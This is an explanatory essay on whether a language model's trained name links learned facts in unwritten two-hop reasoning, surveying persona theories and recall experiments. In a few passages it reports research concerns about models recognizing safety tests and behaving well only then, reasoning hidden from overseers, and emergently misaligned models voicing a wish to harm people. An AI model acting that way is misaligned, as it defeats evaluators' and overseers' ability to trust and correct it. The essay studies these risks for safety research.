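# Assistant identity versus learned facts as the link in two-step recall by language models

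## Two-step recall and how a model comes to have a name

Two-step recall means combining two separately learned facts to reach an answer that neither gives alone. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need it whenever a question depends on an unstated middle term. They often fail unless they can write the middle term down. In one version of the problem, one of the two facts is about the model itself.

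Suppose a company trains a model to be an assistant called X. The training data includes a statement that X answers in German, but no conversation in which X does so. A user then asks the model, in English, what the weather is like today. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it replies, contains neither the name X nor the word "German".

For the reply to come out in German, the model has to put two facts together:

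1. I am X.
2. X answers in German.

A model has a reason to answer in German only if it has both "X answers in German" and "I am X". The first alone is a fact about some chatbot, and the second alone only gives the model a name.

The task is easier if the model is allowed to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. The model writes that it is X, then that X answers in German, and then something like "Es ist sonnig". A model's output becomes part of the text it works from, so once it has written the name X, it can recall facts about X just as if the user had typed the name. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) conjectures that chain of thought helps so much with such questions mainly because a written middle term gives the network a clear, early representation from which to retrieve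 the next fact.

Without written steps, the model has to combine the facts inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning. Models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the first token of the reply largely determines its language. After "Es", the model will continue in German from the text alone. So the network has to work out from a question about the weather that the reply should be in German before it writes anything. To do this, it has to retrieve the name X in one memory lookup and use it to start another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives this dual role of the name as a possible reason why models have trouble with the task.

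The German-speaking chatbot comes from *Taken out of context*, by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023). They took models with no assistant training and trained them further on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answered in German and was made by an invented company called Latent AI. The test prompt asked how Latent's AI would respond to a question about the weather, so the models had to link Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. They partly succeeded. The prompts always included a name or other designation, such as "Latent's AI", so the models could work out which chatbot to imitate without any fact about themselves. In the example of X, the prompt includes no such designation.

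### Reasoning that leaves no text

Both versions require out-of-context reasoning, which uses information learned in training that the prompt does not contain. Evans's short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without first writing "1989" has presumably combined the two facts internally. Evans acknowledges that one often can't be sure the model hasn't memorized the answer, so researchers look for pairings of facts that nobody is likely to have written down.

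It is also unclear when the model combines the two facts. In the 2023 talk *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans gives two possibilities. The model might retrieve one fact and then the other when it is asked the question, or training might already have merged them into a conclusion that the network stores. For X, the merged fact would be "I answer in German", and the model would not need to recall the name at all. A German reply to the weather question is compatible with either possibility.

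Berglund and colleagues ruled out written steps because they worried about a model that recognizes a safety test from descriptions it read in training and behaves well only during the test. If a model could do this only by writing out its reasoning, human overseers could read it and step in, but they can't read reasoning that stays inside the network.

### Two-hop questions

A question whose answer requires combining two facts is a two-hop question, and the item that joins the facts is the bridge. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, write this as the composition of two functions. The function g1 takes a starting item e1 and a relation r1 and returns the bridge. The function g2 takes the bridge and a second relation r2 and returns the answer. The whole question is then

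g(e1, r1, r2) = g2(g1(e1, r1), r2).

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) uses the example of the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Set beside the German example, the parts line up like this:

| Part | Song question | German example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting item, e1 | "Imagine" | the speaker of the present reply ("I") |
| First relation, r1 | performer | name |
| Bridge, g1(e1, r1) | John Lennon | X |
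| Second relation, r2 | spouse | language of replies |
| Answer | Yoko Ono | German |

Lin and colleagues train on the single facts and keep the combined questions out of training, because a model that has seen the combined answer can repeat it without composing the facts. The example of X needs the same precaution, because if the training data included conversations in which X spoke German, the model could copy the habit without using the description.

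The two columns have the same form, but the song question contains far more cues for the model. It includes the word "Imagine" and states both relations, whereas the weather question has no word for e1 and doesn't ask for a name or a language. The kind of answer also differs. The song question requires the words "Yoko Ono", but in the German example the model must speak German, and producing the word "German" would be a mistake. Berglund and colleagues describe the German case as generalizing from declarative information to procedural knowledge, from a stated fact to a way of acting.

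### Where the name comes from

A language model starts out without an identity of its own. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*, developers first pretrain it to predict how a document continues, using a huge collection of books, articles, code and web discussions. To predict text well, the resulting base model has to model the people in the text, so it can continue a politician's speech or a quarrel between two characters in a novel. It can also act as a crude assistant if somebody writes the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI and lets the model fill in the AI's lines.

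Post-training turns this predictor into a dependable assistant by adjusting the network so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning against a reward model that has learned human preferences, and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. The model then replies by default as a character called the Assistant persona. According to what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, post-training mostly refines a character that the network could already simulate.

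The conversations follow a fixed chat format, in which special markers divide the text into user and assistant turns, and the model writes the assistant's turn. A developer may put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the conversation, and many system prompts give the assistant's name. The example of X assumes there is no system prompt. The marker that opens the reply then gives only the role, "assistant", which is the same word whatever the model is called. The name X can therefore affect the reply only through what the network learned in training.

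A model can learn its name from very little training data, judging by one case where the data are public. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Of the roughly 940,000 prompts in its training set, only 220 dealt with who the model is, or about one in 4,300. Tülu 3 learned that Ai2 had made it, but it also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues traced the mistake with a tool that finds training replies resembling a faulty one and counts which features their prompts share. The tool identified one such feature, which was that the user was asking who created an AI model.

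This suggests that part of what Tülu 3 had learned was closer to "when someone asks who made an AI, say Ai2" than to "Ai2 made me". The evidence is limited because it concerns the maker more than the name, it comes from a single model, and the error appeared only some of the time. Still, a model that gives the right name when asked may not have linked that name to itself, and may not be using it when discussing something unrelated, such as the weather.

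### Knowing which one you are

The missing piece may be what philosophers call self-locating knowledge, which is knowing that a description applies to oneself, beyond knowing that it applies to the bearer of some name. Berglund and colleagues explain it with an analogy from the philosophers Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia so severe that he can't remember who he is. He then reads a newspaper article about an actor called Brad Pitt. If the article says that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will do nothing about it, at least until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

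The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Locating Beliefs* (Egan and Titelbaum, 2022) begins with a case from the philosopher John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and stopped when he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He argued that no name or description can replace "I" in the explanation of why he stopped. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept looking for the shopper.

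Such beliefs clearly affect behavior differently from other beliefs, in models as well as in people, though some philosophers deny that they form a separate category. Two assistants, X and a competitor, may have been trained on the same article saying that X answers in German. Both have learned the same fact about X, but only X should switch to German.

Berglund and colleagues also offer a definition of self-locating knowledge that researchers could in principle test, though they claim no great merit for it. A model counts as knowing a proposition if it answers yes to every way of asking whether the proposition is true. Its knowledge is self-locating if it gives an output whenever what it knows about itself implies that this output is the best one to give. In the example, a model might answer yes to "Are you X?" and "Does X answer in German?" but still fail the test by discussing the weather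 in English.

Such a failure may mean that the model has no working link between itself and the name. It could also mean that the link works but the model cannot silently combine the two facts it holds, as with the songs and spouses. The model would reply in English in either case, so researchers have tried to look inside the network.

### Reading and changing activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Any information the model has computed about the text so far must be in these activations.

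Probing means reading information out of activations without changing them. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each with some property, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label. For an activation h, a linear probe can compute σ(w·h + b), where the weights w and the offset b are learned in training and σ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. In the German example, a researcher could use texts where the name X matters to train a probe to detect that name, then apply the probe at the end of the weather question, just before the reply begins.

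A positive reading would show that the name is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about causes.

In steering, a researcher changes the model's activations and observes how the output changes. The researcher finds a direction v in activation space and replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the direction. A direction that represents a character or trait is called a persona vector. Lu and colleagues built one for the Assistant by averaging the model's activations over its ordinary replies and subtracting the average over replies in which it played other roles, from consultants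 to ghosts. They then added multiples of this vector to the activations at a middle layer, at every token position.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) treats steering as the stronger causal test, since a direction can be perfectly readable and still have no influence on what the model does. For X, the test would be informative if strengthening or weakening the assistant direction changed how often the model answers in German, without a matching change on questions about songs and spouses. If both changed, the researcher might only have made the model better or worse at recall in general.

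Post-training teaches the model to reply as X whenever it writes as the assistant, so the fact "I am X" might already be active when it answers a question about the weather, while a fact about John Lennon would not be. This might make it easier for the model to get from itself to "X answers in German" without writing out any intermediate steps. Alternatively, its name might be one more stored fact, which it retrieves only when something in the prompt makes it relevant.

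## Two accounts of a model's identity and what each predicts

An entity fact is a stored association between a named thing and an attribute, such as John Lennon and his wife. A model retrieves the fact when the thing's name or a description of it appears. The entity-fact account treats "I am X" as one of these facts. On this account, the model retrieves its name when a user asks for it, much as it retrieves Lennon's name when a user asks who performed "Imagine", and doesn't use the fact otherwise.

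If this is right, the model may fail to answer the weather question in German for two reasons. Nothing in the question prompts it to look up its own name, and even if it did, the result might be in the wrong form. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* speculates that training on single facts teaches a network to represent the bridge in a form suited to writing it out, but perhaps not to looking up another fact. Post-training conversations teach the model to write "X" when someone asks who it is, and an article about X teaches it what tends to follow the word "X". Neither trains it to use a name that it has retrieved but not written. So the model should do no better with its own name than on questions about singers and spouses, which models often get wrong.

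A milder version draws on *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which suggests, in discussing the limits of its experiments, that the facts a model would need for dangerous reasoning, such as how its developers evaluate it, may be "saliently represented" in the network, unlike trivia. This is a guess about safety-relevant facts in general, and no experiment on names supports it. If it holds for "I am X", the name would still be an entity fact, but one that the model retrieves more easily. Other well-rehearsed facts should have the same advantage, so a comparison with obscure songs would make identity look more special than it is.

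### A name that is already active

According to the persona account, post-training has given the network a state that represents who is speaking whenever it writes as the assistant, so the model does not need to look up its name. In the notation for two-hop questions, the bridge g1(e1, r1) = X is available before the user asks anything, and the model only has to recall one ordinary fact, g2(X, language of replies). *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports a similar idea from Binder and colleagues, who suspect that introspection is two-hop reasoning with only one memory lookup.

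A passage from the scenario *AI 2027*, which a commenter quotes under the post by Marks and colleagues, describes how such a state might arise. A pretrained network has circuitry for simulating any author, and other circuitry that works out from the prompt which author to simulate. Alignment training then fixes some of the inputs to the simulating circuitry, so that the simulated author is always a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot made by a certain company. Because these inputs never change, the model does not have to retrieve them.

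The state must be active by the end of the user's message to affect the language of the reply. Some evidence suggests that the assistant's concerns are active even earlier. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, a 2026 post from the AI welfare organization Eleos, quotes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Partway through the message, before any request, the post-trained model's activations already pointed to words such as "unsafe" and "WARNING". With a normal dose they pointed to "safe". The base model's activations showed no such difference. The post-trained model was apparently assessing the dose as an assistant would while still processing the message, but the experiment does not show that the assistant's name was active.

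### The persona selection model

The best-developed basis for the persona account is the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. Marks and colleagues state it in four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, the characters it can simulate. This includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on.
2. Post-training updates the distribution. Each training reply counts as evidence about what kind of character would have given it.
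3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the prompt continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. To predict what the AI will do, one should ask what the Assistant would do, as the trained network understands that character.

The second part resembles Bayes' rule. Let h be a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, x a user's message and y the reply that the developer trains on. Then

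P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h).

Training on a reply makes a character more likely to the extent that the character would have given that reply. Suppose the training replies contain code with security holes that the user did not ask for. A malicious programmer is more likely to write such code than a conscientious one, so the Assistant becomes more malicious in general. This would explain why models trained on such code sometimes express a desire to harm people. If the prompts ask for insecure code, the same replies are weak evidence about character, and the wider change does not occur. Marks and colleagues offer the rule as a rough guide because they think the evidence goes against a strict reading in which training only updates probabilities.

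An article that describes how the Assistant behaves can also be evidence. It should shift the distribution just as sample replies do, because the network learns about the Assistant the same way it learns about the rest of the world. Besides Pangolin, Marks and colleagues cite Llama Nemotron, a model that took up a coding habit after Hua and colleagues trained it on documents saying it had that habit during evaluations.

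This argument has a gap in the German example. The article is about X, so it is evidence about the Assistant only if the network treats X and the Assistant as the same character, which is the "I am X" link in question. In the Pangolin experiment, the prompt supplied that link. The persona selection model gives a reason to expect an active character whose traits govern the reply, but it doesn't explain how the network comes to identify that character as X.

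It also fits the possibility that training merges the two facts into "I answer in German" before any user asks about the weather. In that case, the network must link them while training on the article. The article has no chat format or assistant's turn, so the Assistant may not be active, and the word "X" would have to activate it. If the network combines the facts only when it replies, the Assistant has to trigger recall of what the network learned about X. A network could do one of these without being able to do the other.

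A network might also make the link without using the name. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues imagines a model trained on documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. If a developer then trains the model to like the beach, it becomes more likely to say it likes football and Renaissance art too, because it now resembles John. The model could pick up X's German in this way if the article also describes habits the model already has.

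### How complete the model is

Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant may not be one consistent character and that the network may not always play it. For example, when given a message that contained only a programmer's placeholder, Claude Opus 4.5 continued with a Python script. They also allow that the network may play the part badly. It may simulate an assistant that can count and still miscount the letters in "strawberry", because the network itself can't count them. This second possibility makes the persona account harder to refute. If the model replies in English, a defender can say that its Assistant speaks German but the network failed to simulate that.

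They are also unsure how much of an AI's behavior the Assistant explains. One extreme is what they call the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. The other is the operating system view, in which the network runs a simulation without wanting anything, and only the characters in it have aims. The router view falls between these two. It holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, for example whichever one keeps the user talking.

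A router could matter for X even if it had no worrying aims. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that its developers train to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics came up. Similarly, a model might play a character called X when the subject is AI and a nameless helper when the subject is the weather. Tülu 3's errors about who created other models would be consistent with this kind of switching, but they don't establish it.

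Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant to explain a great deal. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the network already has, although studies disagree about this. Second, nearly all post-training consists of conversations that a human-like character could have had, so adapting an existing character is probably easier for the network than building something new. Longer post-training could weaken both reasons. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially, but they still count it as one of their two main doubts. The other is whether their account is complete.

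Proponents of the persona selection model draw much of their evidence from representations that the network formed in pretraining and reuses for the Assistant. They warn that current interpretability tools may find these more easily than representations that post-training creates from scratch. If so, researchers will find mostly reused representations, and the persona selection model will look better supported than it is. This matters for the search for a name because, when a developer invents a new one, any link between that name and the speaker has to come from later training, so these tools might miss it.

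### Descriptions that apply to any AI

Both accounts assume that the name matters. In a third, which one might call the generic-AI account, the name makes no difference. The network learns what AIs are like from text about AI systems, and because the Assistant is an AI, its character shifts toward the description whichever AI the text names. The model would answer in German whether its training text described X or a competitor as doing so.

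*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives the main reason to take this seriously. After identical post-training, models pretrained with extra text on AI alignment showed misaligned behavior in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for models pretrained on the ordinary mix. Extra text about misaligned AI also lowered the rate, though by less. The influence of pretraining text therefore lasts through post-training, but models do not always copy the AI in the text.

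Models' descriptions of themselves also look generic. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models behaved in nine kinds of test, such as how often they gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, and then asked each model to predict its own rates. Even when a model could see the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behavior at only 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated with its behavior at 0.28, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer from a shared picture of AI assistants learned from text.

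This evidence is about what models predict, and a model could act on a description without being able to report it. The tests also concerned general tendencies, which can often be guessed fairly well from what the typical AI does. Knowledge of AIs in general would not lead a model to answer in German, because that habit is so unusual.

### Being an assistant and being X

The persona account makes two separate claims: that the Assistant persona is always active when the model replies, and that this persona is tied to the model's name. Identity can link a prompt to the learned fact "X answers in German" only if both are true. If a model has a strong Assistant persona that is only weakly tied to the name X, it will answer a question about the weather helpfully, but in English.

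There is much better evidence that a model's assistant persona is active than that its name is. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that the Assistant is distinct in a model's internal representations as well as in its behavior. But the Assistant may be represented as a role rather than as a named individual. The assistant direction that Lu and colleagues found already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human types, so it is unlikely to encode a name that a developer chose later. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the features that fit the default persona concern answering questions, explaining things and giving advice.

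Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, come closest to separating the two. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features with more or less recognizable meanings, on Google's small model Gemma-3-4B. The model replied either as itself or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of cases for the default Assistant and for every character. A narrower feature, which represents being Gemma, a language model from Google, appeared only in the last of the three layers they studied and was active in 11% to 68% of cases, depending on the character.

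So when the model is given a new name, it keeps the assistant's manner more than its knowledge of being Gemma. This is roughly what one would hope for, since a model playing a dog should not identify itself as Gemma. Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, including story writing, so their method would have missed a name feature that was always active.

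Some older models were clearly assistants but could not reliably tell which one. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) concludes that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked a clear grasp of their identity. Four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. They may have worked out the answer in the chain of thought, so the result does not show that the name is active without it. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial questioning, most assistants that named the wrong developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. One explanation is that a model without a reliable sense of its name defaults to the assistants mentioned most in its training data.

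### What to look for

A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues complained that the persona selection model explains results only after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so supporters could also have claimed success if training on such code had left models harmless. One author replied that the training code looked deliberately bad. He also cited a model that, after training on archaic bird names, answered questions in general as if it were the 19th century. The commenter admitted that this result was harder to explain away. The complaint is still a good reason to write down what each account predicts for X before looking at the results.

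In the table, the model has learned in post-training that it is X, and documents state that X answers in German. Y is another assistant. Unless otherwise noted, the prompt gives no name and the model writes no intermediate steps.

| Test | Entity-fact account | Persona account, with a named persona | Generic-AI account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing just before the reply to the weather question | The name X is absent, since nothing called for it | X is present, as it is before every reply | "AI assistant" is present; X need not be |
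| Steering along the assistant direction | No effect on German beyond any general effect on recall | More German when stronger and less when weaker, with song questions unchanged | Descriptions of X and Y gain or lose influence together |
| Training on documents about X, compared with the same documents about Y | English replies in both cases | German only when the documents are about X | German equally often in both cases |
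| A system prompt that says "You are X" | Large gain, because the prompt now supplies the first fact | Little gain, because the name was already active | No change |
| A system prompt that says "You are Y" | The model follows what it knows about Y | Some German persists, because the trained identity competes with the new name | No change |
| "What language do you answer in?" compared with "What language does X answer in?" | Right about X, often wrong about "you" | Right about both | The same answer for "you", X and AI assistants in general |

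German replies after training on documents about X would count against the entity-fact account, but both of the other accounts predict them. Only the documents about Y can distinguish those two. For the probing row, if training has already merged the two facts, the name could be absent just before the reply even though it linked them earlier.

A model's answers to "you" questions may also be biased in its own favor. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted less harmful behavior when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI agents in general, by 0.09 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap between "you" and X on a question about lying could therefore reflect this bias. Asking about a neutral habit, such as answering in German, avoids the problem.

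Several predictions in the entity-fact column also depend on the assumption that models can't combine two ordinary facts without writing out the intermediate step. Where models can do this, a German reply isn't evidence that identity is special, so the comparison depends on how often they can combine facts about songs, spouses and birthplaces.

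## How well models combine ordinary learned facts

Reported accuracy on two-hop questions without written steps ranges from chance level to almost 90%, and one recent model scores even higher on a few questions. Much of this variation comes from where the model learned the two facts and what kind of thing the bridge is. There is therefore no single baseline for a trained identity, and its results have to be compared with those for facts learned the same way the model learned about X.

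### The invented chatbots

The earliest relevant figures come from Berglund and colleagues' tests with seven invented chatbots. These included the German-speaking Pangolin, a Raccoon that replied with the opposite of an adjective, an Aardvark that gave a country's international calling code, and a Quokka that answered every message with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The models tested, versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, had no identity of their own to attach a description to, so their scores show how well models combine ordinary learned facts without one.

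In the easier test, the prompt named the chatbot. Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 on 300 copies of each chatbot description. The model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without this training, a difference they attributed to noise in the automatic scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), accuracy rose to 17%. Showing the model how some other chatbots did their tasks didn't help unless the descriptions also varied in wording.

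In the harder test, the prompt gave only an alias such as "Latent's AI assistant". The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged 9%, though results differed widely between tasks. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models responded in German to most of the questions meant for Pangolin, which they could hardly have done without combining the two facts.

For X, the 17% matters as much as the 9%. When the prompt named the chatbot, the model didn't have to work out which chatbot was meant, yet it still failed about five times in six. Even small models could recite the descriptions when asked, but they were much worse at following them. So a model that replies to the weather question in English may have linked itself to X and failed only to act on the description. A test of identity needs to measure failures to act on the description separately, for example by naming X in the prompt and counting the German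 replies.

Berglund and colleagues also showed that a described behavior can become a habit. They had LLaMA models write film reviews as Pangolin, with a small reward for cheerful reviews and a far larger one for reviews in German. The prompt did not mention German. After 500 training steps, a model that had learned about Pangolin from the descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time. A second model, whose training documents left Pangolin out, never found the larger reward. Afterwards the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The same could happen to X if its post-training rewarded German even occasionally.

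### Pairs of invented facts

In a more controlled test, the model only has to answer a question, not change its behavior. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Evans made up 693 chains of three names, each linking a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in. Because the facts are fictional, no model can have learned the answer from the internet.

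The models learned the facts through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all in their post-trained versions. Each model saw every fact in 30 wordings, with the two facts of a chain in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written steps, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. The test used the other 243 chains.

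All four models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which is higher when a model gives an answer less probability. Loss can reveal partial learning even when the model's first choice is wrong. The loss on the correct answers was about the same as on answers shuffled at random between questions, so there was no sign of partial learning.

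*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also reports that, after fine-tuning, its models recalled single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning data made no difference for the held-out group of facts.

The four models in the Russ and Hay experiment had already been post-trained as assistants, so post-training alone does not give a model a general ability to combine new facts. This is consistent with both the entity-fact account and the persona account, since neither implies that being an assistant helps with facts about Russ.

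### Facts that appear together

Models combine two facts better when the facts appear close together. Balesni and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B with both facts of a chain in the same training document, and the model's accuracy on unseen two-hop questions rose above chance. Its accuracy was also above chance without any training when they put the facts in the prompt, mixed with the facts of ten other chains.

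The researchers then put other material between the two facts in the training documents. Remarks about Russ and Hay's height and their fondness for climbing did not lower accuracy. Facts about three other couples did lower it, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss still showed slight learning.

The training version may not count as combining facts, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a model to expect Showing after Russ without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

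A developer could easily create the same problem for X by accidentally putting both facts in one document. For example, the assistant might say in a single training conversation that it is X and that X answers in German. A German reply to the weather question would then be weak evidence that the model used its identity to link the two facts, so the test requires them to come from separate documents.

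### A new fact followed by an old one

Fine-tuned facts may differ from facts that appear many times in pretraining, so Balesni and colleagues combined an invented first fact with a real second fact from pretraining. They took the design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. In that paper, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) taught models that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then asked what language people speak in John Doe's city.

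Balesni and colleagues made 17 sets of about 20 facts, each set linking fictional people to real things of one kind. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They trained Llama 3 8B on these facts alone and asked, for instance, who created Nadia's favorite language. The model had to supply the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its pretraining.

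This time it worked, some of the time. The model recalled the new facts in more than 99% of cases and the natural facts in about 65%, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. It can't be expected to combine facts that it doesn't have. If the two kinds of recall fail independently, both facts were available for about

0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

of the questions. Dividing 0.20 by 0.64 gives 0.31, so the model combined the facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could have. This ratio is only illustrative, because all the figures are averages over 63 kinds of question and accuracy varied a great deal from one kind to another.

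The ratio also counts lucky guesses as successes. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the test on the same model and got a similar result, with 17% on the two-hop questions and 67% when the question named the real thing directly. But the model had scored 8% before it learned any of the invented facts. Subtracting those 8 points from both figures lowers the ratio to 9 out of 59, or about 15%. Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose only from 9% before training to 11% after it.

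A second experiment by Shi gives a higher estimate. The new first fact replaced one the model already knew, so that a person became a citizen of a different country. The question concerned something the model knew about the new country, such as its head of state. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had answered 51% to 54% of such questions correctly with their original facts. With the new facts, they answered 30% correctly. Of the questions they had got right before, they got 35% to 37% right. This is close to the one-third figure in the calculation above, although these models also had to stop using an old fact, which X doesn't have to do.

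Shi's main score counts a reply as correct if it contains the right answer, even if it also names the bridge or the old answer. A stricter score that rejects those replies lowers the 30% to between 11% and 21%.

Small models can do better than this with different training. When Shi changed the training objective, Llama 3 8B's score on the questions about people like Nadia rose from 17% to 49%. The 20% figure is for a model that learned its new facts in the standard way.

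### Two facts from pretraining

Models score higher when both facts are natural, but it is then harder to tell whether they combined the facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" by recalling that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. It could also give that answer because the country's name often appears near hers in training text, or guess it because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

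In the paper, Sohee Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. They built a new set of 7,232 questions in which the starting item and the answer never occur together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded questions that a model might be answering from only part of the wording, and counted only those where it knew both facts.

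Of the 41 models tested, the best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. The country figure is based on only 166 questions, compared with 6,975 for the year figure. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

Results differ so much between country and year bridges that an overall average mostly reflects which bridges the researchers chose. None of these questions has an AI assistant's name as its bridge, so the results don't test whether a famous assistant resembles a country. It might, since the model has read a great deal about it.

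Newer open models give less extreme results. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on chains of facts from the database Wikidata, with reasoning switched off. It used a chain only if the model could answer a question about each of its facts. The models then answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. When the prompt included the facts under invented names, along with 16 decoy chains, the models answered all the two-hop questions correctly. For chains of four or more facts, accuracy from memory fell to 12% or less.

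Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose starting item and answer have a direct link in Wikidata. This is a weaker safeguard against memorization than Yang's search through documents. One of their example questions is when the director of *Jaws* was born, and many pages about the film probably mention Steven Spielberg's year of birth, even though Wikidata lists it under him, not the film. Some of the 37% to 64% may therefore be memorization.

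Models are less likely to have memorized the answers to questions that link facts through unusual numerical matches, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. On a set of such two-hop questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31%, while the older GPT-4 got just under 10%. With three hops, Gemini 3 Pro dropped to 34% and Opus 4 to 7%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

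The prompts for the two newer models included a count from 1 to 300 after each question, which contains no information about the answer but gives the network more positions at which to compute. Without the count, their scores were lower, at 46% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17% for Opus 4. There is a small chance that the Gemini figures are too high, because Google offers no way to switch off that model's reasoning and the test had to suppress it indirectly.

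A variation on this test limited the questions to more prominent facts. It bears on the milder entity-fact account, which treats the model's name as a well-rehearsed fact. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, a large gain that has nothing to do with identity. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell slightly, from 60% to 53%, so prominence doesn't help every model. Still, the Opus 4 result supports the worry about comparing a model's name with obscure facts.

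Models from late 2026 can combine more facts. One informal test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 24 newly written prompts, at least 20 attempts at each, and an instruction to answer immediately. One question required Astra to count the letters in the surname of the inventor for whom Belgrade's airport is named, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra got it right every time. Accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, to 62% when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% on the shortest version and between 0% and 4% on the others.

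Astra may have skipped some of the steps, and two dozen prompts are too few for a reliable average, but the model can clearly combine several natural facts without writing anything down. If such a model answered the weather question in German, the entity-fact account could explain it, as long as something had prompted the model to look up its own name. Zero is the wrong baseline for a model like this, and 20% may be far too low.

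### A new fact in second place

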